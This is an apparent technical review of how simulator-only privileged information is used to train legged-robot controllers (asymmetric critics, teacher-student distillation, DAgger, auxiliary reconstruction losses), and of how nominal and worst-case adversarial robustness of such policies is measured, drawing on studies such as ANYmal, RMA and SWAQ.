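# Privileged information in learned state representations for robot control: normal performance and adversarial robustness

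## Privileged information, learned state representations, and how robustness is measured

Privileged information is data available while a machine-learning system is being trained but not when it is in use. In robotics it usually comes from a simulator. To move a simulated robot, the simulator has to compute the friction under each foot, the force of every contact and the exact shape of the ground, so these values are available during training. The physical robot relies on joint sensors, a gyroscope and perhaps a camera. Researchers have developed several ways for a controller to use the extra information in simulation and still run without it on hardware.

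Whether privileged information improves a controller depends on the test conditions. Researchers can measure performance under ordinary conditions or under attack, when an adversary chooses the sensor readings, commands or forces on the robot's body to make it fail. Most work on privileged information reports ordinary performance. Few studies change only the privileged information and then attack the resulting controller, so much of the evidence on robustness comes from comparisons designed for other purposes.

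### What a walking robot cannot measure

A four-legged robot crossing an icy car park can measure the angle and speed of each joint and the tilt of its body, but not the friction of the ground where its front foot is about to land. The full description of the situation, including friction, is the state, $s$, and the sensor readings are the observation, $o$. The problem is partially observable when $o$ leaves out something in $s$ that matters for the next action.

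The policy is the function, here a neural network, that maps the robot's observations to its actions. At each time step the robot receives a reward, a number that the designers define to increase with forward speed and decrease with wasted energy or a fall. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count less. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase its expected return.

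A single observation may look the same on ice and on asphalt. A sequence of observations often doesn't. If the robot pushes off with a hind leg and its body gains less speed than usual, the foot probably slipped. Niu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *From Privileged Control to Deployable Adaptation*, work with a system small enough to show the logic in full. Simplified a little, a quantity changes at a rate $y = a x + d$. The controller can measure $x$ and $y$. It cannot measure the gain $a$ (think of it as grip) or the disturbance $d$ (a steady slope, say). One measurement gives one equation in two unknowns. Two measurements, with $a$ and $d$ unchanged between them, give

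$$a = \frac{y_1 - y_2}{x_1 - x_2}.$$

If the rate is 0.7 when $x = 1$ and 1.7 when $x = 3$, then $a = 0.5$ and $d = 0.2$, so the controller has found its grip without a sensor to measure it. But if $x$ barely changes between the two measurements, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate is useless.

On a real robot, a network does this job without a formula. The history encoder takes a sequence of past sensor readings and actions and computes a vector, the learned state representation or latent, that summarises the robot's situation for the policy. Lee (2026) warns in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that memory helps only if the history contains informative measurements and training teaches the policy to use them. Privileged information helps teach the policy to use the history, but it can't add information that the sensors never picked up.

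### The origin of the term

The idea is older than its use in robotics. Vladimir Vapnik first called it "Learning Using Hidden Information" in an afterword to the second edition of one of his books, according to *A new learning paradigm* (Vashist and Vapnik, 2009). Ordinary supervised learning uses pairs $(x, y)$, an input and its correct label. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) uses triplets $(x, x^*, y)$, where $x^*$ is extra information about the training example, and the finished rule must use $x$ alone. In one of the paper's examples, a program classifies biopsy images as cancer or not. It can learn from pathologists' written reports on old cases, but during surgery it must decide from the image because there is no time to consult a pathologist.

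Vapnik and Izmailov claim that privileged information can speed up learning. With $\ell$ training examples, the error of a learned classifier generally approaches the best achievable error at a rate of roughly $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. If a teacher could also reveal how badly the best possible rule does on each training example, the rate would improve to roughly $1/\ell$, which they illustrate as needing 320 examples instead of 100,000. No real teacher knows those values, so this is an ideal case. The faster rate also only helps a learner reach the best rule that uses $x$ sooner, and the teacher's knowledge doesn't change that rule.

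### How privileged information enters training

Robot training has an obvious place for privileged information: the network that scores actions. Actor-critic methods train two networks side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the return to expect from the present situation, and training makes an action more likely when events turn out better than the critic's estimate. In a common version the comparison is

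$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $V$ is the critic, $s'$ is the next state and a positive $\delta$ counts in the action's favour. Only the actor has to run on the robot, so the critic may as well receive the full simulator state. On ice every gait earns less. A critic with access to the friction value expects less, and a sensible step on ice doesn't get a bad mark for the weather.

This arrangement is called the asymmetric actor-critic. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) applied it to robot manipulation, giving camera images to the actor and the simulator's full state to the critic, and reported large gains in performance and in transfer to real robots. At deployment, the robot uses the actor, along with its history encoder if it has one. The critic is used only during training, as *Attention-Privileged Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains for the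 same algorithm.

Those early results may reveal little about hidden friction. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) points out that each camera image in the 2017 experiments gave a virtually complete view of the workspace, so the actor was missing very little. Also, a policy with memory acts on what it has observed so far, so its expected return depends on that history as well as on $s$. A critic with access to $s$ alone averages over histories, which can bias the policy gradient. According to *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025), Baisero and Amato fixed this with a critic that takes both the history and the state. The 2025 paper also derives an explanation of why asymmetric training should converge faster, but only for linear approximators, not deep networks. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst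 and colleagues (2025) showed that the critic can take any signal that depends on the state and still give unbiased gradient estimates. In their experiments, carefully selected signals matched or beat the full state, so more privileged information is not automatically better, even for a network used only in simulation.

A privileged critic shapes the latent only indirectly, since no term in the training objective asks the encoder to represent friction. Teacher-student training does it head-on. Engineers first train a teacher whose inputs include the privileged information. Then they train a student, which gets only deployable readings, to match the teacher's actions or its latent. Matching the latent means minimising

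$$\lVert z_{\text{student}}(\text{history}) - z_{\text{teacher}}(\text{privileged information}) \rVert^2$$

over many simulated situations. The student's history encoder and its policy network go onto the robot (the policy network can be a copy of the teacher's, now running on the student's latent), and the rest of the teacher stays in the simulator. The four-legged robot ANYmal learned to cross rough ground this way.

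The student can match the teacher only as far as its own readings allow. If two situations produce identical student inputs but the teacher acts differently in them, no deterministic student can copy both actions, as Niu and colleagues prove. A student trained on squared error learns the average of the two actions, which may be wrong in both situations. The reward lost in this way is called the imitation gap. For such cases, Lee recommends letting the student learn its own robust response or giving it another sensor.

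Niu and colleagues trained networks to copy the expert's actions directly. These networks had moderate errors on recorded data but failed when they had to control the simulated system. Another student estimated only the inverse of the gain $a$, and known equations turned that estimate into an action. This student stayed close to the expert and cut tracking error by about 69% relative to a tuned conventional disturbance observer. That comparison changes both the controller's structure and its training data, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the privileged expert. It also measures ordinary performance in simulation, with no attacker.

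An auxiliary loss does without the separate teacher. The policy and its history encoder train by reinforcement learning as usual, and a small extra network $h$ tries to predict the privileged quantities $p$ from the latent $z$:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \lVert h(z) - p \rVert^2.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes the encoder to retain the information in $p$, such as friction or contact forces. Deployment uses the encoder and the policy, and $h$ can be discarded unless the policy takes its predictions as input.

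A project can use a privileged critic, an auxiliary loss and a teacher at once. "Training without privileged information" can then mean several different experiments, and a result from one may not carry over to another.

### The situations that training covers

In a simulator with one fixed friction value, an encoder would have no variation in friction to infer. Domain randomization provides variation by drawing new values for masses, friction, motor strength, sensor noise, delays and outside pushes in each simulated run, and the policy has to earn reward across all of them. Lee writes that this can make a policy robust to conditions within or near the randomized range, but does not guarantee robustness to arbitrary conditions. Lee adds that a very wide range can favour cautious behaviour that reduces speed and precision even on the nominal robot. A policy that can infer the current friction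 from its history has less need for one cautious gait for all conditions.

Copying a teacher also raises a problem of coverage. If the student trains only on states the teacher visited, its first mistake can take it to a state it has no training for, which leads to more mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quantify this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the student errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the teacher's states, a run lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs at most 1, the student's extra cost over the run can reach $T^2\epsilon$. For $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is 10. If the student instead has the same error rate on the states it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the teacher takes over afterwards.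 With $u = 1$, this bound is 0.1.

Their algorithm, DAgger (for Dataset Aggregation), gets its data accordingly:

1. Run the teacher, record the states and the teacher's actions, and train a first student on them.
2. Run the student, and for every state it gets into, record what the teacher would have done there.
3. Add these records to all the earlier ones, train a new student on the whole set, and go back to step 2.

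A privileged teacher in a simulator is well suited to DAgger because it can label any state the student reaches, with no human needed. The improvement disappears if one mistake ruins the run whatever the teacher does next, because $u$ can then grow as large as $T$. DAgger also doesn't reduce the imitation gap, since more labels don't help a student that can't tell two situations apart. The states it collects come from an undisturbed student, and an attacker may drive the robot into quite different ones.

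### When the readings are false

An attack differs from partial observability, which treats missing information as a fixed fact about the sensors, because the error depends on the policy under attack. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard definition of this situation, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, an adversary $\nu$ replaces the policy's reading of the true state $s$ with a false reading $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The policy chooses its action from the false reading, but the next state depends on that action and the true state. The paper gives the example of a GPS error that doesn't change a car's actual position but can cause the car to hit a wall.

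The set $B(s)$ limits the readings the adversary can give the policy. Without it, the adversary could blind the policy completely and the question of robustness would be trivial. A usual choice, in the notation of *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025), is every reading within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true state, $B(s) = \{\hat s : \lVert \hat s - s \rVert_p \le \varepsilon\}$. With $p = \infty$, the adversary can shift each number in the reading by at most $\varepsilon$. A claim of robustness means little without the value of $\varepsilon$ and a list of the sensors the adversary can alter.

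Nominal return is what the policy $\pi$ earns with honest readings:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_{t+1} \,\Big|\, a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Worst-case return is what it earns when the adversary picks the most damaging permitted readings:

$$\tilde J(\pi) = \min_{\nu(s) \in B(s)} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_{t+1} \,\Big|\, a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t))\Big].$$

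The gap is $J(\pi) - \tilde J(\pi)$.

The appendix of the 2020 paper gives a small example. Three states form a ring, and in each the policy can stay or move on to the next. Moving on from state 1 earns 1 point, as does staying in state 2 or 3. Every other action earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, earning a point at every step gives a discounted return of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The adversary may report any state as any other.

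With accurate readings, the best policy moves on from state 1, stays put afterwards, and earns 100. If the adversary reports state 1 as state 2, and states 2 and 3 as state 1, this policy takes the wrong action every time and earns 0, so its gap is 100. A policy that ignores the readings and chooses between staying and moving with equal probability earns 50 with or without the attack, so its gap is 0.

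The coin-flip policy has no gap between nominal and worst-case return, yet it earns only 50, so a study has to report both returns separately. Even worst-case return doesn't always give a single ranking of policies, because the ranking can depend on the starting state. A policy that always stays earns 100 from states 2 and 3 and nothing from state 1, with or without an attack, whereas the coin-flip policy earns 50 from every state. Zhang and colleagues use this example to prove that, unlike in an ordinary decision process, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state.

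They also prove an upper limit on the gap:

$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big).$$

Here $V_\pi(s)$ and $\tilde V_\pi(s)$ are the nominal and worst-case returns from state $s$, and $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference in probability that the policy gives to any set of actions under the two readings. A policy whose actions hardly change between neighbouring readings therefore can't lose much return. But the constant $\alpha$ is large. It equals $2\,[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest reward, or 19,802 in the ring. No policy can lose more than 100 there, so the bound is informative only when no false reading changes the probability of any set of actions by more than about half a percentage point. The theorem gives a useful reason to train for smooth behaviour, but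 the bound would usually be too loose to certify a robot's safety.

The definition assumes that an unattacked policy would have the true state, but the robot on the ice never does. For a controller with a history encoder, the permitted set has to be defined around the sensor readings, and one false reading can stay in the encoder's input for as many steps as the history covers. In the grip formula, a false 0.1 added to one of the rates moves the estimate of $a$ by 0.05 if the measurements are at $x = 1$ and $x = 3$, but by 1, twice the true value, if they are at $x = 1$ and $x = 1.1$. The harm depends on how the controller uses the estimate. In Niu and colleagues' system, a poor estimate near rest matters less because it multiplies a correction that is usually small there too.

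So we can't safely assume that privileged information will make a policy either more or less robust. For example, training an encoder to recover friction may give the policy a more stable representation of its situation or an attacker a sensitive quantity to corrupt.

### Noise, changed physics and attacks

Random noise is the mildest and most common test. It draws readings from $B(s)$ without regard to how much harm they would do. In the ring, if each report names one of the three states at random, the best nominal policy still earns about 56, averaged over the three starting states. The same policy earns 0 when the adversary chooses from the same permitted readings. Testing with noise measures the average return over the errors in $B(s)$, while worst-case return is the minimum over them. With dozens of sensors and hundreds of time steps, random draws will practically never produce the one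 sequence of errors that makes the robot fall.

The difference is just as clear in a physics simulator. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, tested an ordinary, undefended policy for a simulated four-legged walker, without using privileged information. The policy averaged 5,687 points with unperturbed readings, 5,261 with random noise, and −872 with a learned adversary under the same bound as the noise. The negative score means the walker went backwards. Only the perturbation differed between these tests, so the scores isolate its effect.

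A learned attack uses reinforcement learning to choose false readings. The policy is frozen and treated as part of the environment, and the adversary's reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed. The attacker must run the policy many times but doesn't need access to its internals. In principle, this method finds the true minimum return. With neural networks, it finds only the lowest return its search reached, so a published worst-case return may be too optimistic, and a better search could lower it.

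Changed physics differs from falsified readings because the readings can stay accurate when friction drops or the payload doubles, while the same action has a different effect. An adversary that pushes the robot also changes the true state. A policy trained across a wide range of friction values may never have encountered a false joint angle, and robustness to false joint angles may not prevent a fall on ice. Memory also plays a different role in the two settings. Zhang and colleagues point out that when an adversary acts on the world according to a fixed rule, the policy still faces an ordinary, fully observed problem. An adversary that falsifies readings by a fixed rule makes the problem partially observable, so a history of readings can help.

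They show this on a grid with a goal and traps. The memoryless policy, optimal with honest readings, walked into a trap again and again under attack, though it was an exact table with no neural network to fool. A policy with memory, computed to counter that adversary, got close to a perfect score. The adversary stayed as it was, however, and the result leaves open how the new policy would do against an adversary that had trained on it. (Nor is memory a defence by itself. In their simulated robots, recurrent policies that had never trained against an adversary remained easy to break.)

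An adaptive attack avoids that problem because the attacker starts over with the defended controller, instead of reusing an attack trained on an earlier one, and looks for any weakness the defence has left or introduced. When Zhang and colleagues used adaptive attacks on policies with their own earlier defence, returns fell lower than they had under the older attacks.

A clean test of privileged information would train two controllers with the same architecture, randomization and amount of simulated experience, but use privileged information in training only one of them. It would then train a new attacker against each controller. If researchers trained an attacker on one controller and replayed its perturbations on the other, the second controller would tend to look more robust than it is.

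## A walking robot trained by a teacher that can see the terrain

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to walk through mud, snow and rubble without a camera. The controller used only the robot's joint sensors and an inertial measurement unit, which senses how the body turns and accelerates. A network trained on these readings with plain reinforcement learning didn't learn to walk on rough simulated terrain in a reasonable time because the reward was too sparse. So they used two-stage teacher-student training, an idea from an earlier method called "learning by cheating". The teacher in that method copied expert demonstrations, but ANYmal's teacher learned by reinforcement learning.

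### From terrain data to a latent, and back from the sensors

The teacher's privileged input consists of 71 numbers, which come from the physics engine without noise:

- the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, and the slope of the ground beneath it (48 numbers)
- the contact force at each foot, and whether each foot, shin and thigh is touching anything (16)
- the friction under each foot (4)
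- any outside force on the body (3).

A small network compresses only the terrain and contact data into a latent of 64 numbers. The command and the robot's own joint readings bypass this network. Further layers combine the latent with the readings and produce the action, which adjusts the timing and foot positions of a built-in trot. Training the teacher took about 12 hours on a desktop computer, with a curriculum that kept the terrain difficult but passable.

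In place of the terrain encoder, the student has a history encoder, which is a temporal convolutional network. Its input is 100 records taken 20 milliseconds apart, covering two seconds. Each record holds 60 numbers, including joint angles, joint speeds and body rotation. The network slides filters along the time axis, each covering five entries at a time. Deeper layers space those entries further apart or shorten the sequence, so that the last layer draws on the whole two seconds. The encoder outputs 64 numbers, which replace the teacher's latent. The student's action layers start as a copy of the teacher's.

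The student's loss has two parts:

$$L = (\bar a_t - a_t)^2 + (\bar l_t - l_t)^2.$$

Here $a_t$ is the student's action, $l_t$ is its latent, and the bars mark the teacher's values for the same moment. When Lee and colleagues removed the second term, the student did about as well on slopes and under a sideways push but crossed fewer steps. This may be because the action at one instant contains too little information about the terrain to train the encoder to extract what the student will need a moment later.

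The student also generates its own training data, following the DAgger procedure. This matters even more for a history encoder than for an ordinary student, because the encoder's input is the robot's own recent motion. The teacher receives the ground heights, so it rarely trips by mistaking a step for flat ground, and its runs contain few examples of that stumble. The student trips this way often, and each stumble stays in its input for the next two seconds. The teacher supplies the correct latent and action for each moment of that period.

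### What the teacher and the memory contributed

To test whether the teacher was necessary, Lee and colleagues trained a network directly by reinforcement learning, using the teacher's reward and settings but only the readings available on the deployed robot. They compared it with a teacher-trained student with the same architecture and the same 0.4 seconds of history. Over five training runs, the directly trained network failed to learn to balance and could neither walk on a slope nor cross a step.

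The two controllers have the same sensors and architecture, so this is a nearly controlled comparison of nominal performance. However, it is better evidence for the two-stage training method than for privileged information alone, because the student gets both privileged information, through the teacher, and a target action at every step, while the other network gets only a sparse reward. A teacher without privileged information or a critic with it might also have helped, but the comparison includes neither.

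The comparison of history lengths is easier to interpret. The networks had between 20 milliseconds and two seconds of memory and nearly equal numbers of parameters (158,000 to 162,000), so a larger network can't explain the gains. Longer memory helped a great deal on steps, especially when the hind legs reached them, but hardly at all on an even slope. When a front foot hits the edge of a step, a controller with 20 milliseconds of memory loses that information before the hind legs need it. Under a sideways force of 50 newtons for five seconds, the robot strayed 35.5% less from its course with two seconds of memory than with 20 milliseconds.

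Lee and colleagues also froze the trained student and trained a separate network to reconstruct the privileged quantities from the student's internal activity. When the robot's first foot slipped on a wet whiteboard, the reconstructed friction dropped. It rose again about two seconds after the robot returned to normal ground, a delay that matches the length of the encoder's memory. When the robot carried a 10 kg load on its back, the reconstruction showed a downward force, though no such load had appeared in training.

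A separate network can show that the information is present but not that the policy acts on it, so the researchers also calculated how strongly each past reading affected the height command for a foot. In one run, the left front foot caught on a step at about 2.1 seconds, and the readings from that moment still strongly affected the command at 3.4 seconds. This helps the robot clear the step, but it also means that a false reading could influence the robot's steps for more than a second, a possibility the researchers did not test.

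### The forest, the tunnels and the missing adversary

Outdoors, Lee and colleagues compared the student with ANYmal's earlier, hand-engineered controller. The student averaged 0.452 metres per second on moss, compared with 0.199 for the older controller, and 0.338 in mud, compared with 0.197. These averages overstate the older controller's performance because they leave out its falls. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition, the student controlled two robots through four 60-minute missions without a failure. Indoors, with the 10 kg load (22.7% of the robot's weight), it climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm, while the older controller couldn't climb any. The two controllers differ in almost every respect, so these results can't show how much of the improvement came from privileged information rather than memory, the curriculum or reinforcement learning itself.

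The paper calls the controller "radically robust", based on tests with a steady sideways push, an extra load, a wet whiteboard, loose boards and forest terrain. Training added random forces, friction changes and sensor noise. No adversary chose any of these disturbances. The experimenters fixed the size, direction and duration of the 50-newton push in advance, whereas an attacker could apply the same force just as a hind foot caught on a step. The tests therefore don't measure worst-case performance. Blind walking also has an obvious limit, since the robot would walk off a cliff on command. A later ANYmal controller added perception of the terrain ahead.

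### Keeping the policy and learning only the latent

*RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) simplified the second stage by keeping the teacher's policy and learning only to estimate its latent. The robot was the A1, which has four legs and weighs about 12 kg. In the first stage, an encoder compresses 17 privileged numbers (the payload's mass and position, the strength of each motor, friction and the local ground height) into a latent of eight numbers. In the second stage, a history encoder learns to estimate those eight numbers from the last half-second of sensor readings and actions. The loss is the squared error in the latent, with no action term because the policy no longer changes. On the robot, the latent updates 10 times a second and the policy acts 100 times a second.

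Here too, the training data come from the deployable controller's own runs. The policy acts on the history encoder's estimates from the start of the second stage, when those estimates are still random.

Kumar and colleagues then compared controllers in simulation. The physical conditions were slightly beyond the training range and changed about every 100 steps. The results are averages over three training runs, with 1,000 simulated walks for each.

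| Controller | Extra input to the policy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, in simulation only | True latent | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | Latent estimated from history | 73.5% |
| Domain randomization | None | 62.4% |
| System identification | Physical parameters estimated from history | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation, history encoder off | No estimate of the latent | 52.1% |

The student scored only 2.7 points below the expert, so half a second of history contained most of what the policy needed. Switching off the history encoder lowered performance by 21.4 points, but this exaggerates the encoder's value because the policy had learned to depend on a latent. A fairer comparison is with the domain-randomized policy, which never had a latent and scored 11.1 points below the student. That gap still reflects two differences, because the domain-randomized policy lacks both privileged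 training and a history. Kumar and colleagues mention that a policy taking the history as a direct input walked unnaturally and performed poorly, but they give no figures.

System identification uses privileged information and a history, yet it surprisingly did worse than the policy with neither. Their explanation is that exact physical parameters are hard to estimate and mostly unnecessary. Two parameters may have the same effect on the robot's motion, and a latent only has to preserve information that affects the action. This doesn't necessarily hold for every robot. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), explicit parameter estimates and a latent both outperformed an end-to-end baseline, and the hardware trials used the explicit estimates because engineers could inspect them.

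On hardware, the A1 crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic-covered feet in 90% of runs and walked down stairs on a hiking trail in 70%, though it had not trained on stairs. These hazards are again natural ones. The indoor comparisons used five trials per method.

### Making the teacher's latent predictable

In Rapid Motor Adaptation, the teacher's latent is final before anyone finds out whether the sensors can recover it. Fu, Cheng and Pathak (2022), in *Deep Whole-Body Control*, call the resulting mismatch the realizability gap. Their remedy, Regularized Online Adaptation, trains the teacher's encoder, the history encoder and the policy together:

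$$L = -J + \lambda \lVert z^{\mu} - \mathrm{sg}[z^{\phi}] \rVert_2 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z^{\mu}] - z^{\phi} \rVert_2.$$

$J$ is the expected return, $z^\mu$ is the teacher's latent and $z^\phi$ is the estimate from history. The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) treats its contents as a constant, so each distance term changes only one of the two encoders. The last term pulls the estimate towards the teacher's latent, as before. The middle term pulls the teacher's latent towards the estimate, which penalises anything in the latent that the history encoder can't predict. Its weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the teacher can find useful information before the penalty takes full effect. If $\lambda$ stays at 0 and the history encoder starts training only after the teacher has finished, the method reduces to Rapid Motor Adaptation.

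Suppose a blind robot is walking towards ground that may or may not contain a hole. The teacher could set one number in its latent to 1 for a hole and −1 for flat ground. Both cases produce the same history until the robot gets there, so suppose the estimate is 0. The middle term then equals $\lambda$ in either case, and the teacher will keep the signal only if the extra return outweighs this penalty. But the teacher could also shrink the signal to ±0.001, which makes the penalty almost zero, and the policy could magnify it. A small distance between the latents therefore doesn't prove that the student has recovered the information.

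Fu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, in conditions beyond the training range, such as payloads of 5 to 6 kg after training on at most 3 kg. The distance between the latents was 0.31 with Rapid Motor Adaptation and 0.0002 with the new method. Survival rose from 95.2% to 97.4%, and the arm's position error fell from 0.26 to 0.21. Better evidence that the student had what it needed is that its own teacher survived 97.8% of the time, only 0.4 points more. A teacher without the penalty survived 98.3%, so predictability cost the teacher about half a point. (A domain-randomized policy survived 95.8%, but mostly by standing still.)

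Both methods use privileged information, so this comparison is a better test of how that information enters training than of the effect of having it. The comparison also includes no adversarial attacks. If a policy does magnify tiny differences in its latent, it will also magnify tiny errors, and an adversary could exploit that.

### The recipe in 2026

Recent work on robots that carry cameras or pull loads uses much the same two-stage method as in 2020. In *PROOF* (2026), a legged robot's student adds a depth camera, and the teacher supervises it during the student's own runs. Both stages take about 4.5 hours on one graphics card. In *Humanoid Rickshaw Pulling* (2026), the teacher has access to the forces at the rickshaw's handles. The student learns from both the teacher's actions and its latent, as ANYmal's did, before the encoder and policy are trained together. Doubling the latent from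 12 to 24 numbers made no appreciable difference. Other designs shorten the procedure. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) trains teacher and student at the same time with a shared action network, and *SleepWalking* (2026) criticises separate stages for limiting the student to what its teacher can represent.

*RAIWAY* (Nam, Lee et al., 2026) applies Regularized Online Adaptation to a two-legged robot with 20-inch wheels. The privileged information is the position and impulse of each contact between wheel and ground. A contact at the bottom of the wheel indicates flat ground, and one nearer the front indicates an edge. The history encoder estimates the teacher's contact latent from the last 0.2 seconds of readings and commands. For most of training, the policy acts on the teacher's latent. In a final phase that Rapid Motor Adaptation lacks, Nam and colleagues freeze the teacher's encoder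 and keep training the policy on the estimated latent, so the policy can adjust to the errors it will meet on the robot.

Their hardware comparison is more informative about privileged information than the older ones because all the controllers share the same observations, architecture, reward and randomization. Even the baseline has a privileged critic. The baseline climbed a 16 cm step cleanly in 5 of 20 trials and covered 69% of a rocky course on average. Adding the contact latent raised these figures to 14 clean ascents and 83%. Adding both the latent and an explicit estimator of quantities such as body speed and wheel slip raised them to 20 and 95%. The estimator alone also gave 14 clean ascents, but it reduced average coverage of the rocky course to 39%. Nam and colleagues found that most of its estimates were less accurate on rocks, and the policy still acted on them. Each controller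 had only five trials on the rocky course, and the results varied widely.

Incomplete contact information could be worse than none. On a simulated staircase, the robot covered 74.4% of the route with the full contact latent and 57.2% with no contact latent. It covered 50.4% when the teacher's input lacked contact positions and 44.2% when the input included only one contact per wheel. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may account for part of the differences.

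The robot also failed when it was not under attack. After its 20 successes on the wooden step, it reached the top of a ten-step granite staircase in only 3 of 10 trials, although each step was 1 cm lower than the wooden one. The tyre treads couldn't grip the rounded granite edges, and the simulator doesn't model treads. The tyres also bounced more than the simulated ones. This bouncing could produce sequences of readings unlike those in training, and in some trials the resulting oscillation ended in a fall.

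Mehta, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Through the Load*, take the problem of the estimator's own errors furthest. Their four-legged robot carries an unsecured load and should give way when a person pushes on it. The robot has to infer the push from its own readings. If it infers a push that isn't there, it moves aside, and this movement changes the readings behind the next estimate. They train for this feedback in steps:

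1. Train a policy with the true push force and a privileged latent that covers the load and its contacts.
2. Train a recurrent network to estimate the latent, first on the privileged policy's runs and then on runs in which the policy acts on the network's own estimates.
3. Train a force estimator on runs in which the policy received either the true force or none. Then apply one round of DAgger, with the estimator driving the robot and the true force as the label.
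4. Freeze both estimators and continue training the policy on their outputs.

In the last step, the policy might learn to ignore an unreliable force estimate. A penalty for departing from the earlier policy's actions discourages this.

In simulation, the finished robot moved 82.6% as far as the ideal response to a push, compared with 86.5% for a policy given the true force, and the two failed at similar rates (19.8% and 19.1%). The difference was larger when a push had to steer the robot around an obstacle. The finished robot succeeded in 76.9% of these trials, and the policy given the true force succeeded in 92.4%. Normal walking was also slightly less straight. On a real robot that nobody was pushing, the average deviation from a straight path was 4.5 cm, compared with 2.5 cm for a controller without a force estimate. Mehta and colleagues suspect that the estimator was reacting to movements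 of the load. They didn't test a version without the retraining, so how much the retraining contributed is unknown.

*SOLO* (2026) describes a similar final stage that updates a humanoid's terrain estimator on data from the student's own runs. *Load-Aware Quadruped Navigation with Online Contact-based Geometry Estimation* (2026) notes that methods such as Rapid Motor Adaptation suit hidden factors that affect every step of the history, as friction does while a robot walks. They are less suited to estimating the outline of a bulky load, which may leave no trace in the history until the load hits something.

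Retraining on an estimator's own errors also doesn't cover the errors an adversary would choose. In the main simulation test, Mehta and colleagues applied two-second pushes of 6 to 30 newtons from a fixed list, and failures were most common when strong pushes were combined with light loads. They did not search for the timing or direction that would do the most harm. Pushes also serve as commands to this robot, so an attacker could send it off course by pushing it, without falsifying any sensor readings.

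## Reconstructing hidden quantities during a single stage of training

An auxiliary loss lets the deployable controller train in a single stage, without the finished teacher that a student copies in two-stage training. In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues used this approach in their method, SWAQ, to train a humanoid robot to climb stairs without a camera. During training, the latent that drives the robot's actions must also let a second network predict the shape of the ground. The robot runs without that second network.

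### One latent, two branches

SWAQ acts 50 times a second. At each step, it receives 50 numbers, including joint angles, joint speeds, body rotation and the previous action. A recurrent network combines them with its memory of earlier steps, and one more layer produces a latent $h_t$ of 256 numbers. The policy head uses this latent to compute the action, and the decoder uses it to predict simulator values for the next step: the body's velocity (3 numbers), the sensor readings without noise (50) and the ground height at points around the robot (54).

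Both branches train together. The auxiliary term, or reconstruction loss, is the decoder's squared error, weighted to put quantities with different units on one scale. It updates the encoder and decoder but not the policy head.

To see how this term affects the encoder, suppose that two moments in training have almost identical current readings. In one, the robot's foot hit a stair half a second ago and the ground ahead rises by 10 cm. In the other, the ground is flat. If the encoder produces the same latent for both, the decoder does best by predicting 5 cm, which is wrong by 5 cm each time. The gradient from the stair example pushes the latent to raise the predicted height, while the gradient from the flat example pushes it the opposite way. The encoder can reduce both errors only by making the latent depend on the earlier collision, because the two histories differ there.

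Reward alone gives the encoder a weaker training signal than the reconstruction loss does. The reward gradient reaches the encoder through the policy head and depends on whether a slightly different action happened to earn more. The reconstruction loss corrects every predicted number at every step. However, the policy head might still not use the information the encoder retains.

When the history left the position of a stair edge uncertain, SWAQ's decoder tended to average the possibilities, turning sharp edges into smooth slopes. In one recorded climb, the true slope ahead was about 0.3 radians. The decoder estimated 0.175 radians when the foot first hit the stair and more than 0.5 radians 0.42 seconds later. Its estimate approached the true value only after the foot had settled on the first step, a second after the collision.

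### A policy that depends on an estimate

*DreamWaQ* (Nahrendra, Yu and Myung, 2023) also trains a controller in one stage, but its estimator still runs on the robot, a four-legged A1, after training. The estimator uses about a tenth of a second of sensor readings to estimate body velocity, $\tilde v_t$, and to produce a latent, $z_t$, meant to summarise the terrain. The policy computes its action from $(o_t, \tilde v_t, z_t)$.

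The simulator's true velocity is the label for $\tilde v_t$. The terrain latent is trained without terrain labels. A decoder must predict the next sensor readings from it, and a penalty keeps its distribution close to a standard normal. This design is a variational auto-encoder, in which the encoder outputs a probability distribution rather than a single vector. Only the critic receives ground heights and push forces.

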